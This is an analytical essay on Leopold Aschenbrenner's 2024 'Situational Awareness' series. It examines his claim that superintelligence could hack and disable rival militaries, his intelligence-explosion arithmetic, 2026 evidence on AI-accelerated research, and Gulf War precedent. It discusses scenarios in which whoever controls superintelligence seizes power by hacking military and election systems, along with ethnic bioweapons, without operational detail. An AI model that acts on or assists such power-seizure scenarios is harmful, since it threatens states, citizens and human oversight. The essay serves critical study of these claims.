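# The claim in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that superintelligence would let one state hack its rivals' armed forces

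## What the 2024 essay series says about hacking armed forces

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead, a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), in June 2024. He predicts that AI will match human experts by about 2027 and far surpass them by the end of the decade, and he treats this above all as a matter of national security. He argues that the first state to build such superhuman AI will have a decisive military advantage over every other. A lead of a few months might be enough, he writes, partly because an AI with superhuman hacking skill could shut down a rival's armed forces before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers.

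The hacking claim takes up only a few sentences in a manuscript of more than 160 pages, but it is important to the argument. Nearly every other military advance that Aschenbrenner describes requires work in laboratories and factories, which takes time. An attack through computer networks could in principle begin as soon as the AI exists.

### The author and his argument

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critical article on the website Lawfare, dates the release to June 4 and calls the series a "book-sized manuscript". The series has five parts. The first covers the path from the AI models of 2024 to human-level AI, and the second covers the path from there to superintelligence. The third covers four "challenges": giant data centers, the security of AI laboratories, the control of AI smarter than people, and the contest with China. The fourth covers a government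 project, and the fifth contains parting thoughts.

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner about his career in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast episode released with the series. Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. After some economics research, he worked for the Future Fund, a foundation that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his business collapsed in November 2022. He then joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than their makers. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 and told its staff that he had leaked information. By his own account, the leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and the company also held against him a memo warning that its defenses against foreign spies were far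 too weak. When the series appeared, he was starting an investment firm that would bet on human-level AI arriving within the decade, so he had a financial interest in the forecast.

The forecast begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Aschenbrenner means an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or any other employee who could work remotely at a computer. He measures progress towards AGI in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for a model with improvements in the algorithms. He extends recent trends to predict AGI in about 2027.

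In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI can do AI research, a developer could run millions of copies of it day and night, and that they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He calls this an intelligence explosion. It would end in superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best humans across cognitive tasks. He allows for delays and sketches a slower schedule in which the explosion ends in 2028 or 2029.

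Aschenbrenner (2024) expects China to join the race in earnest once its leaders see what is at stake. He thinks it could build power stations and data centers faster than the United States, and could steal algorithms or finished models from American laboratories. He also expects Washington to step in. His summary of the chapter *The Project* forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and in the chapter itself the leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a review in The New Atlantis, notes that he both predicts and calls for such a project. He wants an American-led alliance to be about two years ahead of its rivals. It could use some of that lead to work on safety and then, once the outcome was clear, offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return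 for rules against proliferation.

All of this advice assumes that being ahead brings military dominance. Aschenbrenner takes a decisive military advantage to mean the ability to "obliterate the military power of a rival without taking significant casualties". He thinks this advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Nuclear states protect themselves through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. He thinks superintelligence would probably take this away, mainly through better sensors, tiny drones and missile defense.

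### Hacking in the chapter on superintelligence

Towards the end of *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner lists six things superintelligence could do: automate all remaining cognitive work, solve robotics, speed up science, set off an industrial boom, provide an overwhelming military advantage and overthrow the US government. He mentions hacking under the last two.

In its military entry, "Situational Awareness" says that even early "cognitive" superintelligence, meaning AI that exists on servers and has no robots yet, might be enough for an overwhelming advantage: "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme can deactivate adversary militaries". The entry says nothing else about hacking, and the words "perhaps" and "some" mark this as a guess about an unspecified method. The rest of the entry depends very little on that guess. The next sentence begins "In any case" and turns to the historical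 link between technological progress and military power. The entry then discusses drone swarms, robot armies, new weapons of mass destruction and laser-based missile defense, and compares the result to a modern army meeting a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets.

The entry on overthrowing the government is more confident. Aschenbrenner writes that even without robots, the superintelligences "would be able to hack any undefended military, election, television, etc. system". The target he has in mind is the US government rather than a rival state, and the attacker is whoever controls the superintelligence, which could be an American company. Television stations and voting systems matter much more to someone seizing power at home than to someone trying to stop a foreign army. Besides hacking, the AIs would persuade generals and voters, outcompete nations economically, and design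 a bioweapon and pay someone in bitcoin to make it.

The word "undefended" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it makes the claim much weaker, since armed forces do defend the networks they depend on, with varying success, and breaking into an undefended system doesn't require superintelligence. Aschenbrenner may have meant systems without an equally capable AI to defend them. That would be a far stronger claim, because no system in the world had such a defense in 2024. He does not explain which he meant.

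One line in the same chapter comes closer to explaining how such hacking would work. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will find "exploits in the human code too subtle for any human to notice". An exploit is a technique that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owners do not want. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know about it, because they have had zero days to repair it. An AI that could find such flaws in bulk by reading human-written code would have a large stock of zero-days, and an account of superhuman hacking could sensibly start there. But Aschenbrenner uses the line, alongside a famous surprise move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to illustrate how superintelligence would surpass people in quality as well as speed, and he does not connect it to armed forces.

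### A lead of years and a lead of months

*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on the contest with China, gives the full military argument. It makes two claims, one much stronger than the other, and hacking plays a different role in each.

Situational Awareness claims that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, while robot factories produced the results in enormous numbers. He mentions millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Hacking comes first in his list of what to expect: "superhuman hacking that can cripple much of an adversary's military force". He states without hedging that we will see this, though he limits the effect to "much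 of" the force. He then adds robot armies and drone swarms and, "more importantly", weapons nobody has yet imagined.

The long-lead claim depends on rapid invention and manufacture, so it would still hold if superhuman hacking turned out to be useless against armies. Aschenbrenner concludes that a couple of years' lead "would mean complete dominance". He admits that the limits of science are unknown and that many frictions could slow things down, but he believes that this dominance would not require godlike advances.

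A few paragraphs later he introduces the short-lead claim, and the tone changes. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he writes, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Perhaps possessing the first superintelligences would suffice, even before their owner had deployed them widely. He gives three examples of how:

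- "superhuman hacking abilities that could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries";
- drone swarms, "more limited" than those of the long-lead claim, that threaten every opposing leader and official, and their families, with instant death;
- advanced bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, or for which the attacker withholds the cure.

Aschenbrenner hedges nearly every step of this argument. He starts from an "if", calls the conclusion "plausible", adds a "perhaps" and offers the three methods only as examples. Quoting him as predicting that a few months' lead will let one state disable another's army overstates what he wrote.

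Hacking matters more to the short-lead claim than its place in a list with drones and pathogens would suggest. It is the only one of the three that could go ahead from a data center with nothing else in place, because someone has to build even a limited number of drones, and someone has to make and spread a pathogen. It is also the only one aimed at the armed forces themselves. The drones and diseases, as "Situational Awareness" describes them, work by terror or mass killing, and a state whose leaders were under threat would still have its missiles and submarines. Without hacking, the claim is about blackmail, and a government that still had nuclear weapons could respond with threats of its own.

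The "pre-superintelligence militaries" could still have advanced AI, although the phrase suggests the armed forces of 2024, with their old software and human system administrators. On Aschenbrenner's account, a rival only months behind the leader would have roughly human-level AI, possibly in millions of copies. It could use those copies to find and repair flaws in its own military software. Whether that would hold off a superintelligence is an open question that neither chapter discusses.

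Aschenbrenner hedges the claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive, but his policy argument partly relies on it. He calls hopes for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful", and one of his reasons is that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". In a footnote, he argues that the nuclear arms reductions of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained almost nothing. If a lead of months on AGI were decisive, a secret crash program could win everything, and no government could trust the others not to start one. This premise is conditional in the footnote, but he concludes much more firmly in the main text that any such agreement would be extremely unstable when the race is close.

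Other parts of the chapter fit the short-lead claim poorly. When Aschenbrenner turns to safety, he compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead and treats the second as a nightmare in which both sides rush through the intelligence explosion, new weapons repeatedly upset deterrence, and a narrow American win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". Two months does not seem to be enough in this scenario to disable the opponent's forces. In another footnote, he describes a period in which states will want to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before their owner gains "a sufficient physical advantage". His examples are missile defense and drone swarms, which have to be built. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that he is covering several scenarios and called the quick victory no more than plausible. Still, these passages suggest that when he imagines a close race in detail, he does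 not picture hacking deciding it.

### The missing account of the attack

Neither chapter describes how the hacking would work. Aschenbrenner does not name the systems the AI would attack, whether radars, radios, supply databases or the computers inside weapons. He does not explain how it would get into them. Many sensitive military systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so an attacker on the internet would need some way to reach them, such as an infected device that someone carries in. He also does not discuss how long the damage would last, or what soldiers could still do by radio, by hand or with weapons that need no network.

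"Situational Awareness" says in one passage that the hacking will "deactivate" militaries, in another that it will "cripple much of" a force, and in a third that it will "shut down" militaries. These are very different results for a general planning to exploit the attack. A force that has lost much of its strength can still fight with what remains, and if that includes nuclear weapons, the attacker has not won.

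"Situational Awareness" gives less detail about hacking armed forces than about countering nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, it names the parts of a plan, with sensors to find the submarines, small drones to infiltrate and sabotage, and interceptors to stop whatever is launched. It gives no such sketch for hacking, and no precedent. The only actual hack in the chapter on China is in a footnote about computer chips, which mentions that cybercriminals broke into Nvidia and took design secrets. That theft of information has little bearing on whether an attacker can stop an army from fighting.

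If superintelligence is as far beyond people as Situational Awareness supposes, no human in 2024 could have written down its plan of attack, which would excuse Aschenbrenner's silence about it. He compares facing superintelligence to watching an expert finish the video game Minecraft in 20 seconds, which even most ordinary players cannot follow. The comparison is a reason to expect surprises, but it gives no particular reason to expect that superintelligence could hack a rival's armed forces, because even a very powerful mind would have to use the connections and flaws that a given military system happens to have.

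### What he told Patel

Aschenbrenner discusses hacking more in the interview than in the essays, though less of that discussion concerns armed forces than one might expect. When Patel first brings up military power, Aschenbrenner talks about the Gulf War, then about finding nuclear submarines with sensors and destroying them with millions or billions of mosquito-sized drones. He does not mention hacking in that answer.

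Hacking comes up next in a discussion of espionage. To show how much people underrate what states can do, Aschenbrenner cites an Israeli company whose software could break into any iPhone given only the phone number, the stockpiles of zero-days that intelligence agencies keep, and the American infiltration of an "air-gapped atomic weapons program". Patel asks whether he means Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and he confirms that he does. These are real cases, and Stuxnet is evidence that an air gap can fail and that code can break machinery. Aschenbrenner uses them to argue that AI laboratories need much better security. The attackers in these cases targeted a phone or a single installation, which is a much smaller target than an entire armed force in wartime.

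In the interview, the hacking target Aschenbrenner mentions most often is the rival's data centers. He says that the United States should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project". Later, arguing that the government will never leave superintelligence in private hands, he asks whether Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, will be the one to launch such an attack on a Chinese data center. Attacking data centers is a more modest idea than disabling an army, but it might matter more in a race, since a leader who could keep the rival's AI from running would extend a lead of months.

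Patel objects that such powers already exist, since Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, could order his engineers to find zero-days in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replies that the government would shut them down. This is convincing about Microsoft, but it also implies that a successful hack does not settle a conflict if the victim can still use force against the hackers. A foreign state would find it harder to reach the hackers than the US government would in Redmond, but it might have missiles it could use against them.

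Aschenbrenner makes his strongest statement on military hacking in the part of the conversation about arms control. He says superintelligence is decisive because it will produce either some new weapon of mass destruction or "some super hacking ability that lets you completely deactivate the enemy arsenal". Shortly afterwards he adds that whoever gets three months ahead wins. He leaves out the "perhaps" he used in the essays, although people hedge less when they talk. Earlier in the conversation he had called a three-month lead incredibly dangerous, with deterrence changing every few weeks.

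A few minutes later he is more careful, telling Patel, "I have some uncertainty on how easy that decisive advantage will be." He is pretty confident of the advantage if the leader has robots and has had superintelligence for two years. He says only that it is possible earlier, and the routes he mentions are tricking the opposing generals, new bioweapons and an unspecified "paradigm" that deactivates enemy nuclear weapons.

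Aschenbrenner also describes an early period in which the leading state has superintelligence on its cluster but no robot factories yet. Its rival knows what is coming and has every reason to destroy the data center first. Patel points out that a cruise missile would be enough. Aschenbrenner agrees that the site would be hard to defend, and the only option he sees is to threaten nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did to protect West Berlin. He calls this a terrible option. A state that could already shut down its rival's armed forces through their computers would have much less to fear from the missile.

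## How a lead of months could become a large gap in ability

At the pace of progress Aschenbrenner saw in 2024, a state three months ahead in AI would have only slightly better models than its rival, which is hardly enough to disable an army. His claim that a short lead could be decisive therefore depends on the intelligence explosion. If AI research speeds up enough, three months could bring as much progress as years did before, and a three-month lead would become a much larger gap in ability.

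### A hundred million automated researchers

Situational Awareness bases its estimate on the number of computer chips that AI companies would own by 2027. Aschenbrenner expects tens of millions of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, counted in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. In a footnote he works out how much thinking they could do:

- GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that such models read and write. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens.
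- An hour on an A100 cost about $1, so he assumes that each GPU produces 33,000 tokens an hour. Thirty million of them would produce about a trillion.
- He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
- A trillion divided by 6,000 is roughly 170 million. He rounds this to 200 million "human-equivalents" and then halves it, to leave GPUs free for experiments.

A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers in 2024. On this estimate, it would soon have 100 million automated ones. Aschenbrenner thinks it could instead run perhaps a million copies at 100 times human speed.

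The inputs are rough. A chip's retail price is an indirect measure of what it can produce, and the figure for human thought is based on one's own internal monologue. Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers matter little, and he is right that a fivefold error would not hurt his argument. But the calculation assumes that each copy is as good as a human researcher. It estimates how many automated researchers there could be once AGI exists, but not when AGI will arrive.

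He then estimates how much progress these workers would make. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about 0.5 OOM a year, so the decade of progress he expects in a year or less comes to 5 OOMs. His estimate requires roughly a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold, so much of the extra effort could be wasted. The pace of progress would need to grow only with the sixth root of the effort. He estimates that 5 OOMs is about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high school student. This time the jump would start from AI that already matched expert researchers.

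### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two states follow the same path three months apart. At the trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, the leader is 0.125 OOMs ahead, a factor of 1.3. At ten times that pace, it is 1.25 OOMs ahead, a factor of about 18. The table also covers two intermediate speeds and a lead of one year.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
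|---|---|---|
| Trend (0.5 OOM a year) | 0.125 OOM, a factor of 1.3 | 0.5 OOM, a factor of 3 |
| Twice the trend | 0.25 OOM, a factor of 1.8 | 1 OOM, a factor of 10 |
| Three times the trend | 0.375 OOM, a factor of 2.4 | 1.5 OOMs, a factor of 32 |
| Ten times the trend | 1.25 OOMs, a factor of 18 | 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000 |

These factors measure efficiency. A factor of 18 means that the leader could train an equally good model with an eighteenth of the computing power, or a better one with the same amount. It does not make the leader's armed forces 18 times stronger, and no known formula converts efficiency into military strength.

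*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to convert efficiency into ability. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The paper's figures imply that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points, and it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. At the old pace, a three-month lead is a factor of 1.3 in efficiency, or about two points. One point separates Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 from its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the rival's model is one or two small updates behind. At ten times the pace, the same lead is a factor of 18, or about 19 points. That is more than the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the rival's model seems more than a year out of date.

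The larger gap would be temporary. When the leader's explosion begins, the rival is still progressing at the old pace, so the gap grows from 0.125 OOM to 1.25 over three months. Then the rival's own explosion begins and the gap stops growing. Once the leader has used up the easy gains and slows down, the rival catches up within three months. If the explosion lasts a year, the leader has its full advantage for about nine months, and it would have to prepare and carry out any attack in that time. This assumes the rival has equally good researchers and as many chips as the leader, and that nobody sabotages its work. A rival with fewer chips might fall further behind.

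A more efficient method yields a better model only after someone trains one with it, and large training runs took months in 2024. Aschenbrenner expects perhaps one or two big runs during the whole intelligence explosion, each using several orders of magnitude of improvements. He suggests using one order of magnitude of efficiency to finish a run in days rather than months. A leader with an advantage of 1.25 orders of magnitude could do that, but it would use up most of the advantage. Ability would also rise in jumps, so a three-month lead might put the leader a whole generation of AI ahead at one moment and very little ahead at another.

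### The objections Aschenbrenner answers

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most important obstacle, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Without more chips, a hundred million automated researchers might spend their time waiting for results. He accepts that a million times more effort will not make progress a million times faster, but argues that it could still make progress ten times faster. Researchers can test many ideas with few chips. The first Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed only eight GPUs for a few days. Situational Awareness estimates that by the time of the explosion, a laboratory could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Colleagues at AI laboratories also told him that most projects could use three to ten times less computing power by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments.

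Aschenbrenner credits the best version of the objection to a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet the leading laboratories make most of the important progress with perhaps a thousand people. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of chips. Aschenbrenner answers that few of the academics worked on language models, and that they do not know the unpublished details of how laboratories train their models and cannot work at 100 times human speed. These are fair points about academics, but they do not establish the factor of ten. He supports that number mostly by saying he finds it "hard to believe" that so many excellent automated researchers could not manage it.

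Later research weakens the argument from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. In other words, some improvements help only with a great deal of computing power. In an extreme case, automated researchers would invent excellent methods and then have to wait for someone to build the data centers needed to use them. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful reading, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they knew that more chips were coming. If the chips stopped coming, they might look for other methods.

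Another worry is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner accepts this but disputes the size of the effect. He estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If each 100-fold improvement also allowed 100 times more automated research, and the next one required only ten times more, each improvement would allow more than enough research to produce the next.

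The tenfold figure looks too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, which would mean a factor of 16 to 81 over four years. They also count the chips used for experiments as research effort, and these grew about threefold a year. Their central estimate is that research effort and algorithmic efficiency grew at about the same rate, so doubling the effort roughly doubles the efficiency. That is a much lower return than Aschenbrenner's, and whether progress sustains itself then depends on how much better AI improves research. Aschenbrenner's second reply, which still holds after this correction, is that even if progress eventually stopped sustaining itself, going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would be such a large one-time boost that several OOMs of progress could come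 first. That might be enough to support the short-lead claim.

The last tasks that resist automation could also slow AI research. If AI does 70 percent of a researcher's job, the remaining 30 percent soon limits the pace. Aschenbrenner agrees that even very good AI assistants would speed up progress only modestly, and he expects the last part of the job to be hard to automate. He thinks this would delay the intelligence explosion by a couple of years at most. In his slower schedule for this case, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, by 3 or more a year later, and by 10 or more in 2028 or 2029.

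### Evidence from 2026

That schedule is specific enough to check against evidence from late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, placed staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

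This matches the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, but it is very uncertain. METR said the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found a factor of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The tests favor tasks whose results are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

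Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, reports that employees using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of this kind for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. If the staff were even half right, research work would be going six times faster while the models improved only twice as fast. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects a difference of this kind, because AI assistance adds no chips or data and researchers find the easiest ideas first. He takes the difference as a sign of how much AI already helps, but it is equally a sign that these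 bottlenecks limit progress.

Doubling the pace once is also different from self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, writing before METR's report, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or training compute. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort grows when AI gets better, and how much better AI gets when algorithms improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They set the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the capabilities index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

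As a rough comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that speedup is about 9 percent a point. They think the survey figure is probably too high, so the real return may be lower still. But they think the return is rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why the speed of progress alone cannot show whether progress has become self-amplifying. In its model, progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

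Anthropic's statements shifted over the year. In July, it wrote in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. The company had also defined a warning line, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this line, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. According to Infobae, a later system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at a factor of 1.7. METR's higher figure also covers newer models that Anthropic had not released.

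At OpenAI, people still did much of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. They improved rapidly, but their abilities were uneven, and Aschenbrenner expected such unevenness to delay full automation.

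The evidence therefore supports the beginning of his story better than its end. If METR's doubling is applied to the trend in algorithms, laboratories had probably reached a pace at which a three-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.8. The short-lead claim needs something closer to the factor of 18. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That may be right, but it extends a short and disputed trend through the stage where the bottlenecks should matter most. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

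An acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, with slower gains in messier fields. Such an uneven acceleration would fit the short-lead claim better than the long-lead claim, because a computer can quickly check some of the work of finding software flaws, but not the work of designing a new weapon and getting a factory to produce it.

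### How the lead could disappear

A rival could also steal the leader's results instead of repeating the work, which the argument so far has assumed it must do. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a rival that copies them has the finished model, provided it has enough chips to run it. Aschenbrenner fears that a thief could take the weights in the middle of the intelligence explosion, get the automated researchers too, and continue from the same point. The faster progress becomes, the more work a single theft saves, so at ten times the trend rate, copying the leader's current model would save a rival far more work than it would have in 2024.

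Stolen methods could be nearly as valuable. The 5 OOMs in Aschenbrenner's estimate consist of better algorithms, and an employee can memorize some of those and leave with them. Aschenbrenner says academics contribute so little because they lack knowledge that laboratories keep to themselves, so a spy who obtained it would remove one of the leader's main advantages. Anthropic seems to share the concern. It told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to make its models harder to steal by the time it crosses its warning line.

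Rivals may also catch up by ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The delay may be different for particular skills such as hacking. At the trend rate of algorithmic progress, four months brings a 1.5-fold improvement. At ten times that rate, it would bring a 46-fold improvement, so a rival that stayed four months behind throughout could still face a much more capable opponent. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about companies and states, arguing that a small difference in technical skill could open a large gap in power.

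Public comparisons may understate the lead because they compare models that people can use. METR's report covered three Anthropic models that the company had finished training between July and October but had not released. In a military race, a government would have even more reason to keep its best model secret. Secrecy would stop rivals from studying the model and leave them unsure how far behind they were.

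The leader may voluntarily give up its advantage by spending time on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants, while its rival catches up. If the leader stops for three months, it loses a three-month lead. If it instead slows to three times the old pace while its rival proceeds at ten times, it loses a gap of 1.25 OOMs in a little over four months. A leader with a two-year lead could slow down this much and stay ahead, but one with a lead of a few months would have to choose between the safety work and the military advantage, at the stage when, according to Situational Awareness, people would have "extremely scarce time to make the right decisions".

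## The wars and conquests offered as evidence

A large lead in AI would help a state win battles only if it produced better weapons or more skill in using them. Aschenbrenner argues from history that it would. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with very few losses. He attributes the victory to technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and thinks superintelligence could produce a lead of that size in a few years.

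Situational Awareness predicts a century of military progress in under a decade, so each year would bring at least ten years' worth. A state two or three years ahead in superintelligence could then have weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of its rival's. Aschenbrenner doesn't make this calculation explicitly, but it would explain why he compares a lead of one to three years with the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He illustrates the pace with a sped-up twentieth century, in which an army goes from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles in a couple more, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

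### The Gulf War in numbers

Aschenbrenner writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, that the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and that the Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops against such defenses. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. He gives 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He summed this up as a "100:1 kill ratio" when talking to Patel.

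Most of these figures are about right. In *Victory Misunderstood*, a study of why the coalition lost so few people, Biddle (1996) counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops. His tank numbers also fit. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the coalition's air campaign, which destroyed about 48 percent, or roughly 1,800, before the ground war began. The American VII Corps, which fought the elite Republican Guard, then destroyed as many as 1,350 more and lost no more than 36 armored vehicles to enemy fire. The Iraqi death toll is harder to check because nobody knows how many soldiers Iraq had there.

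The description around the figures is less accurate. Aschenbrenner leaves out the six weeks of bombing before the 100 hours, and on Biddle's numbers more than half of the tank losses happened in those weeks. The Iraqis also did not match the coalition in numbers. Biddle finds the coalition clearly outnumbered them in the theater as a whole, although in some of the most important battles the Iraqis had at least as many troops as their attackers.

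One of these was the Battle of 73 Easting on February 26, in which three American cavalry troops attacked a larger Republican Guard brigade in prepared positions. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes.

### Technology and Iraqi mistakes

Biddle agrees that the coalition needed its technology but denies that technology was enough to explain its low losses. If better tanks were the explanation, units with older tanks should have suffered more. But two divisions of US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's thermal sights or advanced armor, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled unit playing the enemy with simulated Iraqi-type tanks almost always beat American units with the best equipment.

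Biddle's explanation is that the Iraqis made mistakes that have severe consequences against modern weapons. The Republican Guard parked its tanks behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground. The sand stopped no shells, and on a flat desert it revealed each tank's position from thousands of meters away. Observation posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. The lack of warning did more harm than it would have in an earlier war, because weeks of air attack had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles. Many of the tanks at 73 Easting were probably empty or short of crew when the shooting started.

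Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of the battle in which he could change the technology and the mistakes separately. The attackers had 68 armored vehicles.

| American attack | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
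| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| 1991 technology, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Against a defense without mistakes, attackers with the same American technology and skill lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles. This weakens the inference from the Gulf War that a 20-year lead wins by itself, since a future rival may defend itself much better than Iraq did. But the table also partly supports Aschenbrenner, because correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis, and few armies make almost no mistakes. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect the defense has to be.

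The numbers come from a model of a single battle, and Biddle himself warns that simulation is not reality.

### The replies to Biddle

Four analysts disputed Biddle's account in 1997. He describes and answers their objections at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997). Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's "situation awareness", roughly its better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield, and complained that Biddle had built a theory on one short engagement. He replied that the simulation takes up only about eight of his article's 40 pages.

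The most relevant objection comes from Daryl Press, who argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill alone would have been enough to win easily. His evidence for technology was the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the American M1 tank's armor had made it nearly invulnerable. Biddle answers that the Iraqis there were terrible shots. At least 76 of their best tanks scored only 4 to 11 hits in total at point-blank range, yet they still knocked out four M1s by hitting the thinner armor on the sides and rear.

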